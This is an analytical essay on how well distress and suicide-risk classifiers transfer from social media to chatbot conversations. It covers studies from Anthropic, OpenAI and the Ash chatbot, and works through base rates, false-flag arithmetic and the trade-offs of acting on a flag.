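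The objection about BERT is stronger. A more capable model might find signs of depression in Black Americans' language that this one missed. But the result still shows that a company can't assume equal accuracy for the two groups, even if it trains on both.

### Weibo and Twitter

A change of language usually brings a change of platform with it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, collected 1.8 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, by users who took part in forums for seven disorders and by a control group. For four of the disorders, including depression, they compared the posts with an existing Twitter dataset. In each of 73 LIWC categories, such as sadness or family, they calculated

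log(frequency in the disorder group / frequency in the control group)

and then measured how similar these profiles were between groups. If each disorder had its own way of showing in language, depressed Weibo users should resemble depressed Twitter users. Instead, the groups resembled other groups on the same platform more than they resembled people with the same disorder on the other one. Symptoms, life events and posting hours followed a similar pattern.

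The method probably exaggerates how similar the groups on each platform are. They all share one control group, so any quirk of the controls makes them look alike. Jin and colleagues found their Weibo controls by searching for everyday words, including "breakfast", "hot pot", "snacks" and "travel". People chosen this way probably write a lot about food and leisure, which would make every Weibo disorder group seem to write little about them. Relative to controls, the Weibo groups did use fewer food and leisure words than the Twitter groups. Jin and colleagues call their comparison descriptive and say that it can't separate culture from language, platform or sampling.

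They also compared two kinds of posts from the same Weibo community. Models identified which group a user belonged to with an average F1 of 0.95 from posts in the disorder forums and 0.84 from posts on users' own timelines. Explicit clues, such as the name of a disorder, were about four times as common in the forum posts. Hiding those clues lowered F1 by less than 0.02 for both kinds of posts, so the models could still use other differences to tell the groups apart. It is unclear what those differences are, because the labels were based on forum membership and self-disclosure rather than diagnosis.

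*Cross-Domain Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media* transferred a depression classifier from one language to another, which Jin and colleagues did not do. It used plentiful Twitter data to improve detection on Weibo, where labelled examples were scarce. The adapted model outperformed both earlier transfer methods and a model trained on Weibo alone, by at least 3.4%. Twitter data evidently helps detection on Weibo, but the gain is modest, and the method adapts the model to the new platform rather than using it unchanged.

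### What to expect on chatbot conversations

A model trained on public posts will probably still detect some distress in private conversations. Text messages and therapy journals both contain usable signs of mood, and in Liu and colleagues' study the word-based model kept a positive correlation on text messages without retraining. How well a model will work on private text is much harder to predict, so a company that used a published accuracy figure from Twitter or Reddit to describe distress detection in its chatbot would be guessing.

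Tieleman and colleagues avoided part of the problem by training on chatbot conversations from users of Ash. But those users came for help with their mental health, so they differ from people who use a general chatbot for their homework. Prompting a large language model also avoids the narrow training set, since such a model was trained on far more varied text than the models in these studies. But someone still has to write the prompt, choose the threshold and check the results. If they use American English conversations for all three, the threshold may work as badly for a user in Manila as Ali and colleagues' models did.

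The company has to measure accuracy again in each setting and for each group of users, which takes many labelled cases. If the true sensitivity is 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 250 people who are in distress. Ali and colleagues' test included 15 depressed Nigerian users, which would give a margin of about 20 points. Measuring ten groups to within five points would take about 2,500 people in distress. The company may not know its users' race or first language, so it might have to ask volunteers to provide these details and fill in a questionnaire.

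Even an excellent result on text messages wouldn't show that a classifier works on chatbot conversations, which differ from messages to friends. A friend already knows about the divorce or the sick parent, so the sender may not mention it, while a user who wants advice from a chatbot has to explain. The same user may spend the next hour asking for help with a spreadsheet. These features, which tweets and text messages lack, could make distress easier to detect in some cases and harder in others.

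## How do chatbot conversations differ from tweets as evidence of distress?

A tweet is usually a short remark to an audience. A chatbot conversation is longer and more private, and the user usually wants help with something. This gives a distress classifier more text per person, but much of it may be about other people or fictional characters.

### What people tell a chatbot

Some people tell chatbots things they don't tell anyone else. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), several people with mental-health disorders were more willing to share sensitive thoughts with a language model than with a clinician. Adolescents who self-injure describe something similar in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, where one calls AI "almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human". Such direct disclosures should raise a classifier's sensitivity, since it no longer has to infer mood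 from indirect signs such as pronoun use.

A chatbot can also ask follow-up questions, which nobody reading old tweets can do. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, tested an automated interviewer, an animated character, on US soldiers who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Each soldier answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on an official form that went into their military record, then on an anonymous form, then in conversation with the character, though some filled in the official form last. The character began with small talk and used prompts such as "Can you tell me more about that?" The soldiers reported more symptoms to the character than on either form.

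The comparison with the anonymous form suggests that conversation has a benefit beyond anonymity. But only 24 soldiers had usable data, and they always completed the form before talking to the character, which worded the questions slightly differently. In a second, larger sample, the effect was similar but fell just short of statistical significance.

A follow-up question could also help with ambiguous messages. If someone asks what people say to their family once they've decided not to be here any more, the chatbot can ask whether this is for a story. A novelist will probably say yes, but a suicidal user who wants to be left alone might too, so the answer is useful without being conclusive.

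### How the chatbot's replies change the evidence

Chatbots differ in how often they ask questions. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with three chatbots: GPT-4.1, the companion app Replika, and Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have created. They had a language model label each user message by type of vulnerability and each reply by type of response, then estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond in each way.

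When users expressed distress with no outside cause, such as a feeling of hopelessness, Replika was 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question. It was also 13 points more likely than GPT-4.1, though that gap could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice instead. Over four weeks of weekly conversations with the same people, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

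Chu and colleagues caution that the differences between chatbots may come partly from the data. The Replika and Character.AI users chose which conversations to donate, while the GPT-4.1 users took part in a controlled study. Still, the change in GPT-4.1 suggests that how often a chatbot asks questions can change even without a new model launch, which could distort trends in how often a classifier flags distress.

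The chatbot's replies also affect how a classifier should interpret the user's next message. "Yes, most nights" can't be interpreted without the question before it. But a classifier given both sides of the conversation may treat the chatbot's words as evidence about the user. A reply such as "that sounds exhausting and lonely" adds two distress words to the conversation, even if the user complained only about a late train.

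### Fiction, pasted text and other people's problems

Chatbot conversations can contain language about depression even when the user is not distressed. Users ask for stories, essays and leaflets on the subject, ask how to help a depressed friend, paste in the friend's messages, and play characters who are in despair. This topic confound is probably a bigger problem in chat than on Twitter, and it lowers a classifier's specificity when the aim is to find users in distress.

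Researchers who want to study sincere conversation often have to discard a lot of data. Chu and colleagues kept 98 of 496 donated Character.AI conversations, removing those that were too short and those in which the user was telling a story or playing a character unconnected to their own life. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes a similar filter for WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The filter uses a language model to keep casual conversation between a real user and an AI assistant and to discard character play and simple writing tasks.

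Filtering out fiction can also remove real distress, because some people find it easier to describe a character who wants to die than to say it about themselves. A filter that drops all fiction will miss these people, which lowers sensitivity.

### Anthropic's study of 4.5 million conversations

The largest worked example is Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). The company searched a random sample of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from two weeks in April 2025 for "affective" ones, in which people engage with Claude personally because of an emotional or psychological need. These included coaching, counselling, companionship, relationship advice, and romantic or sexual role-play.

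Anthropic first tried out its definitions on WildChat. According to its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), requests for content, such as advertisements for coaching businesses, sample assessment reports and fiction, made up a large share of the first pilot sample. These resembled emotional conversations in subject but were writing tasks. Anthropic therefore had a small Claude model screen out conversations that were mainly for producing content before sorting the rest by type.

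To check the labels, three human raters labelled 11 conversations, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled 100 more independently. The conversations came from users who had volunteered them, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. Humans and Claude agreed on 93.9% of the content-creation labels and 84.3% of the conversation types. With about 100 conversations, the true rates could plausibly be 87% to 97% for content creation and 76% to 90% for conversation type.

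Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations were affective, and analysed 131,484 of them. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. When only 2.9% of conversations are affective, even a low error rate among the other 97% could matter a lot, and 100 volunteered conversations are too few to measure that rate.

The 2.9% also doesn't measure how many users are in distress, because it includes people who want career coaching and leaves out distressed people who ask only for practical help. To check how much its categories missed, Anthropic had Claude identify which conversations in a separate sample of 116,015 were emotionally significant to the user. The categories covered 86% of these. The rest often involved medical questions, dream interpretation or poetry. Anthropic deliberately excluded these as requests for information, although people who ask medical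 questions, for example about a lump, may be terrified.

The filtering also seems to have left in some of the topic confound. Anthropic told Claude not to count conversations that were only about counselling, such as writing case summaries. Yet according to the published results, some people in the counselling category were using Claude to create clinical documentation and draft assessment materials. These users are probably therapists doing paperwork, and two separate filters should have removed them.

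Another weakness is that the study could mix other people's text with the user's own. Claude's labels took into account anything typed or pasted into the chat, including a friend's diary, but not attached files, even if the file was the user's own diary.

### What happens when a classifier ignores the subject

Anthropic also measured whether users sounded happier by the end of a conversation. It instructed Claude to rate only how sentiment is expressed and to ignore the subject completely, the opposite of a keyword search. In the prompt's example, Claude should rate "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive.

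This rule makes sense for measuring tone, because without it a calm conversation about a parent's funeral might count as negative throughout. But it would be dangerous in a distress classifier, because the sentence could come from a dying patient who has accepted their illness or from someone planning suicide. A classifier that looked only at tone would miss the person planning suicide, and one that looked only at the subject would flag the patient as well.

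The table applies both rules to Anthropic's example and three invented messages.

| Message | Subject only | Tone only |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you proofread my leaflet on suicide prevention?" | Flag | Neutral |
| "I feel such peace thinking about death" | Flag | Positive |
| "I want to scream, this spreadsheet broke again" | No flag | Negative |
| "I cry every night and nobody notices" | No flag | Negative |

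The subject rule can't distinguish the first message from the second, and the tone rule can't distinguish the third from the fourth. A classifier that required both a worrying subject and a negative tone would still miss the second and fourth messages. It would need to classify messages by what the writers are saying about themselves, which requires the whole sentence and often the rest of the conversation.

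Anthropic's sentiment ratings matched the existing labels in public datasets for 92.4% of film reviews, 84.1% of examples from a second sentiment dataset and 67.6% of tweets. The best published system reached 73.4% on the tweets. Only the tweet test included "neutral" as a third option, which makes the task harder. Most of the disagreements that Anthropic reviewed arose because its prompt rates the tone of the language rather than the writer's opinion of the subject. None of these tests shows whether the ratings detect distress.

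The comparison over time worked as follows:

1. Anthropic kept coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal-advice conversations with at least six user messages.
2. Claude rated the sentiment of the first three and last three user messages on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".
3. Anthropic converted the ratings to numbers from −1 to +1, so that each step on the scale was worth 0.5.
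4. It subtracted the first score from the last and averaged the results.

The average change was slightly positive. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare.

Part of the rise in positive tone may come from the way people ask for help. Someone might begin with "my husband has left and I can't stop crying" and end with "thanks, I'll ring the lawyer tomorrow". The tone has improved, but mainly because the user has moved from the problem to a practical step. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in a footnote and says it measured expressed language rather than emotional states.

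Ignoring the subject also causes a rarer but more serious error. The method records an improvement if a user arrives in despair and becomes calm because they have decided to end their life. In a conversation of 50 messages, it also skips the middle 44, where the user may have explained why they were calm.

### Why the crisis banner flags fiction

Anthropic tried to remove fiction from its affective-use study, but its crisis-banner classifier is designed to flag fiction about suicide or self-harm. Anthropic says the banner offers helplines, a chat with a trained professional, and other local resources. These resources come from ThroughLine, a company with a network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries.

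The two choices are consistent because a flag has different consequences in each system. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is suicidal, *B* the benefit of showing the banner to someone who is, and *C* the cost of showing it to someone who isn't. Showing the banner is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit *B* is 100 times the harm *C*, the banner is worth showing whenever *p* is above about 1%. *p* could easily be that high for a conversation about a fictional suicide, since some people who write such scenes are writing about themselves. *C* is much larger for a more intrusive response, such as sending the police. If *C* were half of *B*, *p* would have to be above 33%.

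The number of flags matches the number of true cases only if there are as many false flags as missed cases. Suppose that 1,000 users mention suicide in one day, of whom 200 are having suicidal thoughts, 300 are worried about someone else and 500 are writing fiction. A broad classifier that flags 95% of each group would flag 950 users, although only 200 are having suicidal thoughts.

| | Having suicidal thoughts | Worried about someone else | Writing fiction | Total |
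|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 190 | 285 | 475 | 950 |

This works well as a trigger for a banner. It reaches 190 of the 200 suicidal users, and the 760 users flagged by mistake see a helpline number that they can ignore or pass on to a friend. But the total of 950 flags is nearly five times the actual number of suicidal users, because the 760 false flags far outnumber the 10 missed cases.

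Even a banner can do harm when it is shown unnecessarily. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), the instructions for a language model that checks flags on the mental-health chatbot Ash describe a false flag as "jarring and distressing" for the user. The harm also grows with repetition. A novelist who sees the banner while working on every chapter may stop noticing it, and would then be less likely to use it if they ever needed it.

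### Long histories and missing ones

A chatbot conversation can run to hundreds of messages, and the evidence of distress may be spread across them. A user might say on Monday that they lost their job, on Wednesday that they gave away their dog, and on Friday that they feel fine. In principle, the longer record should help, because a classifier that processes all of it can combine signs from separate messages.

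Language models are less reliable at judging a long conversation than a single message. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. For the older Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%. These tests scored Claude's replies, not the banner classifier. The longer scenarios also varied in severity, so the gap isn't purely an effect of length.

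Chu and colleagues found that a language model's labels stayed largely the same whether it was given 4, 8, 12 or 16 previous messages. Switching to a different language model changed three to five times as many labels as changing the number of messages did. But they were labelling what each message expressed, and a few previous messages are often enough for that. Their test doesn't show whether a person's earlier conversations would help identify someone at risk.

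Earlier conversations are often unavailable. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, examined 87 chatbot apps and found controls that let people delete conversations, chat without saving, turn off the chatbot's memory or use it without an account. Each of these controls can reduce the history available to a classifier.

Several people may also share one account. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared a chatbot account, with about three users per account on average. A classifier that adds up signs of distress across such an account may combine one person's insomnia with another's divorce and flag a level of distress that no single user has. It could also miss someone who wrote only a small share of the messages. Some of the 36 people the team interviewed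 kept separate free accounts for private questions, so the shared account would hold only their less personal conversations.

Anthropic's affective-use study avoided these problems by treating each conversation separately. Its sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, so it can't show whether someone was having one bad evening or had been getting worse for months.

### Do users hold back when they know they are monitored?

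If people disclose less when they know that a classifier is monitoring their conversations, its sensitivity will fall. There is good reason to expect some drop in disclosure, but most of the evidence comes from other settings.

Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Observer Effect in Social Media Use*, followed several hundred people who had agreed to let researchers collect their Facebook posts. For each group of participants, the team used earlier posts to forecast what members would have written if they hadn't joined the study, then compared the forecast with their actual posts. Most people used fewer first-person pronouns than forecast. One group, whom the researchers describe as withdrawn and prone to stress, also used fewer words for anxiety, anger and negative emotion.

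These are among the signals that word-based depression classifiers use, and they faded in a group that is especially important to detect. The same group also used fewer positive words, which might partly offset the change in its scores. The study had no comparison group, but when the team repeated the posting analysis with 150 random dates before enrolment, it found almost no similar changes.

How much people disclose seems to depend on who they think is watching. Lucas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people revealed more to an animated interviewer when they believed it was automated than when they believed a person in another room was operating it. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9% of participants gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason for hiding suicidal thoughts from a mental-health professional. Volunteers in *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide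 prevention* describe people who stop texting when asked for their name or location, and who fear that the service will call the police. So an automatic banner may deter fewer people from disclosing distress than a system in which staff can read the conversation.

Several studies come closer to chatbot monitoring:

- Song and colleagues found that people who shared an account softened their wording, avoided personal topics or deleted conversations because the other users might look. They had good reason to, since 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted to reading other people's chats.
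- *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (2024) reports interviews in which people felt that a chatbot was monitoring them, and concludes that this feeling can make users hold back. One man worried that the chatbot might call his boss.
- Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, compared a chatbot that said it would forget the conversation with one that said it would remember. People felt more comfortable answering questions about loneliness with the forgetful one, but only if those questions came in the first session. After a first session about hobbies, the difference was no longer significant.
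- Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to use one. The option to delete their data raised it most, although many doubted that deletion would really work.

The last result creates a dilemma for monitoring, because deleting chat history may encourage people to say more but also removes context that a classifier could use to assess them.

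Some people, however, disclose a lot even after a clear warning. WildChat's users had to agree twice that their conversations could be collected and published. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that other researchers still found sensitive information in the data after automated tools had tried to remove names and email addresses. But these users had accepted the terms, and anyone who objected could leave.

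In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (2025), Saha argues that people may become more guarded once they believe that a chatbot records and studies their words, but offers no new data on chatbots. None of the studies discussed here tested this by telling only some chatbot users about a distress classifier and comparing what the two groups wrote. Users seem likely to become more guarded, but how much is unknown.

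Guarded users also make classifiers hard to test. Anthropic checked its affective-use labels on conversations that users had chosen to send to the company, and those users were presumably among the least worried about being read. A distress classifier tested on the same kind of sample could look more sensitive than it is, because the sample would include few users who hide their distress.

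## How many flags are wrong when serious distress is rare?

In any given week, few users of a general chatbot show signs of serious distress. A classifier that wrongly flags only a tiny share of the other users can therefore still produce more false flags than true ones. The number of false flags depends mainly on the base rate and the classifier's specificity. OpenAI has published estimates that can stand in for the base rate, but its post gives no figure for specificity.

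### OpenAI's estimates

In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users and messages show three kinds of warning signs.

| Warning sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the one for messages is broader.

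Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts the user rates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users: 1.2 million for suicide, 560,000 for psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million for emotional attachment. Some users show more than one sign, so adding these numbers up would count them more than once.

ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions more than 900 million weekly users. Its *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (October 2026) mentions 1.2 billion users, which may not be a weekly count. With 900 million weekly users, a rate of 0.15% would mean 1.35 million people a week, but the rate may have changed as the users and the model changed.

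OpenAI calls its figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change significantly. In a footnote on the trade-off between precision and recall, it compares detecting rare distress to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimates that one message in 10,000 contains signs of psychosis or mania.

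The post gives no error rates for the detection itself. Most of its other percentages are about ChatGPT's replies. For example, the 71% to 77% agreement among clinicians was about whether a reply was desirable, not whether a user was in distress. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether the 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged or an estimate already corrected for errors.

Anthropic found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*. That rate is similarly low, but it measures a risk to users' judgement, and a user can be misled without being distressed.

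The 0.15% figure probably leaves out many suicidal users. Platformer cites a survey in which 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 reported having serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year and one age group, and it includes thoughts that people never wrote down. In the calculations below, a "case" is a user whose messages explicitly show suicidal planning or intent, since that is what OpenAI tried to count.

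### From the base rate to false flags

Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. As a share of all users, the true flags are Se × π and the false flags are (1 − Sp)(1 − π). The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore

PPV = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to a flag.

Suppose 0.15% of 800 million weekly users are in serious distress, and a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 1.14 million of the 1.2 million users in distress, but also 1% of the other 798.8 million, or about 8 million people. Only 12.5% of its flags are correct.

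| Specificity | True flags per week | False flags per week | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.14 million | 80 million | 1.4% |
| 99% | 1.14 million | 8 million | 12.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.14 million | 800,000 | 59% |
| 99.99% | 1.14 million | 80,000 | 93% |

These rows are illustrations, not claims about OpenAI's system, which could be better or worse than any of them.

Specificity has to be above about 99.86% for more than half of the flags to be correct, and higher still for rarer conditions. OpenAI estimates a rate of 0.07% for psychosis or mania, and at that rate only 40% of flags would be correct even with a specificity of 99.9%.

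Sensitivity has much less effect than specificity on the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier in the second row caught every case, that share would rise only from 12.5% to 13.1%. If raising the threshold increased specificity to 99.9%, the share would rise to 43%, even if sensitivity fell to 50%. But the classifier would then miss 600,000 people a week instead of 60,000.

A specificity of 99.9% is easier to reach on a chatbot than on social media, where the classifiers came nowhere near it. Most chatbot users are asking about things like recipes and spreadsheets, and no sensible classifier would flag them. Suppose that 0.3% of users discuss suicide without being suicidal, and that the classifier wrongly flags 30% of them and nobody else. Its specificity is then 99.91%, although it is wrong about nearly a third of the hard cases. All 720,000 of its false flags fall on people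 such as novelists, nurses and worried friends. A company that reports only its overall specificity could hide a serious topic confound.

### Many messages, many chances to be wrong

The figures above are per user, and specificity per message has to be higher still. At 99.9% per message, the chance that a user who is not in distress gets at least one false flag in 200 messages is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

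if the errors are independent. To bring this down to 0.1% per user, the classifier would need a specificity of 99.9995% per message, or one false flag in 200,000.

An easier remedy is to flag a user only after several flagged messages. Under the same assumptions, requiring two lowers the chance of a false flag to 1.8%, and requiring three lowers it to 0.11%. But a three-message threshold would miss someone who mentions a plan once and then changes the subject.

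The remedy also works less well in practice because errors cluster. A novelist who spends an evening on a suicide scene may send 50 messages that look alarming, enough to exceed any reasonable threshold for flagged messages.

Wrong flags also add up over time. If a classifier wrongly flags a different random 0.1% of unaffected users each week, it will have flagged about 5% of them after a year.

### Correcting a count of flags

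A company that counts flagged users can work backwards to the number of true cases if it knows its error rates. The share of users it flags, *q*, is the sum of true and false flags:

q = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. The table applies it to a classifier that has a sensitivity of 95% and flags 0.15% of users. In the previous table, 0.15% was the true share rather than the share flagged. The error rates are again invented.

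| Specificity | Estimated true prevalence | Cases among 800 million users | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.158% | 1.26 million | 100% |
| 99.95% | 0.105% | 840,000 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.053% | 420,000 | 33% |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 99.8% | Below zero | Impossible | Impossible |

Between the second row and the third, specificity changes by a twentieth of a percentage point and the estimated number of cases halves.

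The last row is impossible if OpenAI's 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, because a classifier with a specificity of 99.8% would flag 0.2% of users even if none of them were suicidal. In that case, the specificity of OpenAI's classifier must be at least 99.85%, so the 99% in the earlier example can't describe it. This limit doesn't apply if the 0.15% is already a corrected estimate.

Missed cases can make the flagged share lower than the true prevalence. If a classifier with a specificity of 99.95% and a sensitivity of only 50% flagged 0.15%, the true prevalence would be 0.20%, a third higher. Without the error rates, an outsider can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

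Measuring specificity this precisely is hard. Suppose a company tests its classifier on 1,000 users who are not in distress and gets no false flags. A classifier with a specificity of 99.85% would pass the same test about one time in five, and the table shows that all of that classifier's flags could be wrong. Even with 10,000 such users and five false flags, the plausible range for the true prevalence is about 0.035% to 0.14%. The labels need to be just as accurate, so a questionnaire that misclassifies 15% of healthy people can't be used to measure an error rate of one in 2,000.

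It takes much less work to check the flags themselves. If reviewers take a random sample of flagged users and find what share are true cases, then

π = q × PPV / Se

With 400 flags, of which 267 are correct, the estimate is 0.105%, with a plausible range of about 0.10% to 0.11% if the sensitivity is known. Reviewers can't measure sensitivity from the flags alone. They also have to look for missed cases among the users whom the classifier did not flag. In this example there is about one missed case per 19,000 unflagged users, so reading unflagged conversations at random would be too slow to be practical. Reviewers could concentrate on users who scored just below the threshold, but they would then miss suicidal users whose messages show no sign of distress, such as someone who asks only for a recipe.

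Small changes in specificity can also distort a trend, and averaging over millions of users doesn't remove the distortion. If the true prevalence stays at 0.105% while an update lowers specificity from 99.95% to 99.9%, the share of users flagged rises from 0.15% to 0.20%, and distress appears to have grown by a third. Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release new figures within a year to show whether its changes had reduced the problem. That comparison would be informative only if the error rates were known at both dates. OpenAI cautions that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

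### When a flag is worth acting on

A classifier can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. The rule that justified Anthropic's banner is that acting on a flag is worthwhile if the probability of distress, *p*, is above C/(B + C), where *B* is the benefit of a correct flag and *C* is the harm of a false one.

The same rule can be written in terms of odds, which separates the evidence from the base rate. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common a piece of evidence is among users in distress than among other users. Bayes' rule then becomes

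p/(1 − p) = L × π/(1 − π)

and acting is worthwhile if

L > (C/B) × (1 − π)/π

At a base rate of 0.15%, the last factor is about 666. With the same ratios as before, showing a helpline banner (*B* is 100 times *C*) requires an *L* of about 7, while calling the police (*B* is twice *C*) requires an *L* of about 333. A flag from a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity has an *L* of 95, which is easily high enough to justify showing the banner but far too low to justify calling the police.

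With a specificity of 99.9%, *L* rises to 950, averaged over all flags. Some flagged users have written out a plan, while others scored barely above the threshold, and *L* for the second group might be 50. So although an *L* of 950 seems to justify calling the police, the average doesn't justify calling them for every flag. A company should apply the rule to each score, which leads to a much higher threshold for calling the police than for showing the banner.

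The rule also treats *C* as fixed, but at this scale it wouldn't be. With a specificity of 99.9%, the classifier would send the police to about 800,000 people a week who hadn't expressed any suicidal plan or intent. Police forces couldn't handle that many visits, and other users would hear about them and stop confiding in the chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured *B* or *C* for either response, so the ratios of 100 and 2 are guesses. The guess for the banner could be off by a factor of ten without changing the answer in this example, because the required *L* would still be only 67, but the case for calling the police has no such margin.

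Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in September 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy. The article contrasts this with human therapists, who have to report a client who is a danger to themselves. Someone in therapy is much more likely to be suicidal than a random chatbot user, and a therapist can ask questions before deciding whether to report. The same rule could therefore justify a therapist's report but rule out one based only on a classifier's flag.

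Human review can strengthen the evidence before a step with serious consequences. At OpenAI, trained people review a flag before the company alerts a user's trusted contact. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of true flags and reject 95% of false ones. If 12.5% of flags were correct before review, 72% of the flags they confirm would be correct. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's, which is optimistic because both judge the same words.

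Review also takes a lot of staff. The classifier with 99% specificity would flag 9.1 million users a week. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. With 99.9% specificity, it would take about 4,000. OpenAI's trusted-contact feature needs far fewer because it covers only serious safety concerns among users who have named a contact. Still, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

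### Why studies report much better figures

The social-media studies often reported that most of their flags were correct, partly because researchers deliberately made cases common in their samples. If 0.15% of users are cases, a random sample of 10,000 users contains about 15, and finding 250 would take a sample of about 167,000. Researchers therefore recruit cases and controls separately. This is a sensible way to measure sensitivity, but it makes the share of correct flags depend on how many of each they recruit.

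The table takes four classifiers from earlier sections and calculates what their precision would be if only 0.15% of people were cases.

| Study | Cases in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags in the study | Correct flags at a base rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Choudhury and colleagues, Twitter | 50% | 63% | 78% | 74% | 0.4% |
| Ernala and colleagues, patient model | 69% | 70% | 89% | 93% | 0.9% |
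| Facebook posts and medical records | 17% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Yates and colleagues, Reddit | 8% | 57% | 98.4% | 75% | 5% |

(The first row assumes that the team balanced the two groups for testing, and the last that the test data had the same mix as the whole dataset. The third uses the approximate values implied by the AUC.)

The first two models and the last have similar precision in the column for the studies, where between 74% and 93% of their flags are correct. At a low base rate, the Reddit model is five to 12 times as precise as the other two because its specificity is much higher. Its test included about 12 controls for every case, so most of its flags could be correct only if it rarely flagged controls.

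The last column isn't a forecast, because these models looked for depression or schizophrenia, not suicidal planning. Depression is far more common. At a base rate of 6%, about 15% of the Twitter model's flags would be correct. That might be good enough to decide who sees a link to a questionnaire, but it is far below 74%.

The calculation also assumes that specificity stays the same outside the study, which depends on who the controls were. Yates and colleagues chose controls who had never used a mental-health term, which makes it easy for a classifier to avoid flagging them. Many chatbot users discuss mental health without being ill, so the model's specificity among them would probably be lower. A test made up entirely of conversations about suicide will make specificity look worse than it would across all users, because it leaves out conversations about everyday tasks such as recipes and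 spreadsheets.

OpenAI also fills its safety tests with conversations that are likely to provoke bad replies, and says the error rates don't represent average traffic. In more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of GPT-5's replies complied with the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. This kind of test is good for comparing two models, but a distress classifier also needs a test on ordinary conversations, large enough to reveal an error that affects one user in 1,000.

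## How have distress classifiers done when tested on chatbot conversations?

Most published tests use messages that clinicians or language models wrote for the test. This makes it easy to include many true cases, but it doesn't show how many messages from real users a classifier would wrongly flag. An audit of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, comes closer to showing this because it used real conversations.

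### The audit of 20,000 Ash sessions

Slingshot trained its chatbot, Ash, to detect signs of suicide and self-harm and to suggest a crisis line. A separate classifier monitors the user's messages in two stages. A fast model flags any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model checks those flags. If the slower model confirms a flag, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

*Beyond Simulations*, by four Slingshot employees and two academics, examined 10,000 random sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December:

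1. A language model, called the judge, assessed each session four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
2. The team set aside the sessions that the safety classifier had also flagged.
3. Two psychologists read the remaining flagged sessions, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
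| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, and Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

(In September, one positive assessment out of four was enough to flag a session. In December it took three, because the clinicians couldn't keep up with the false flags.)

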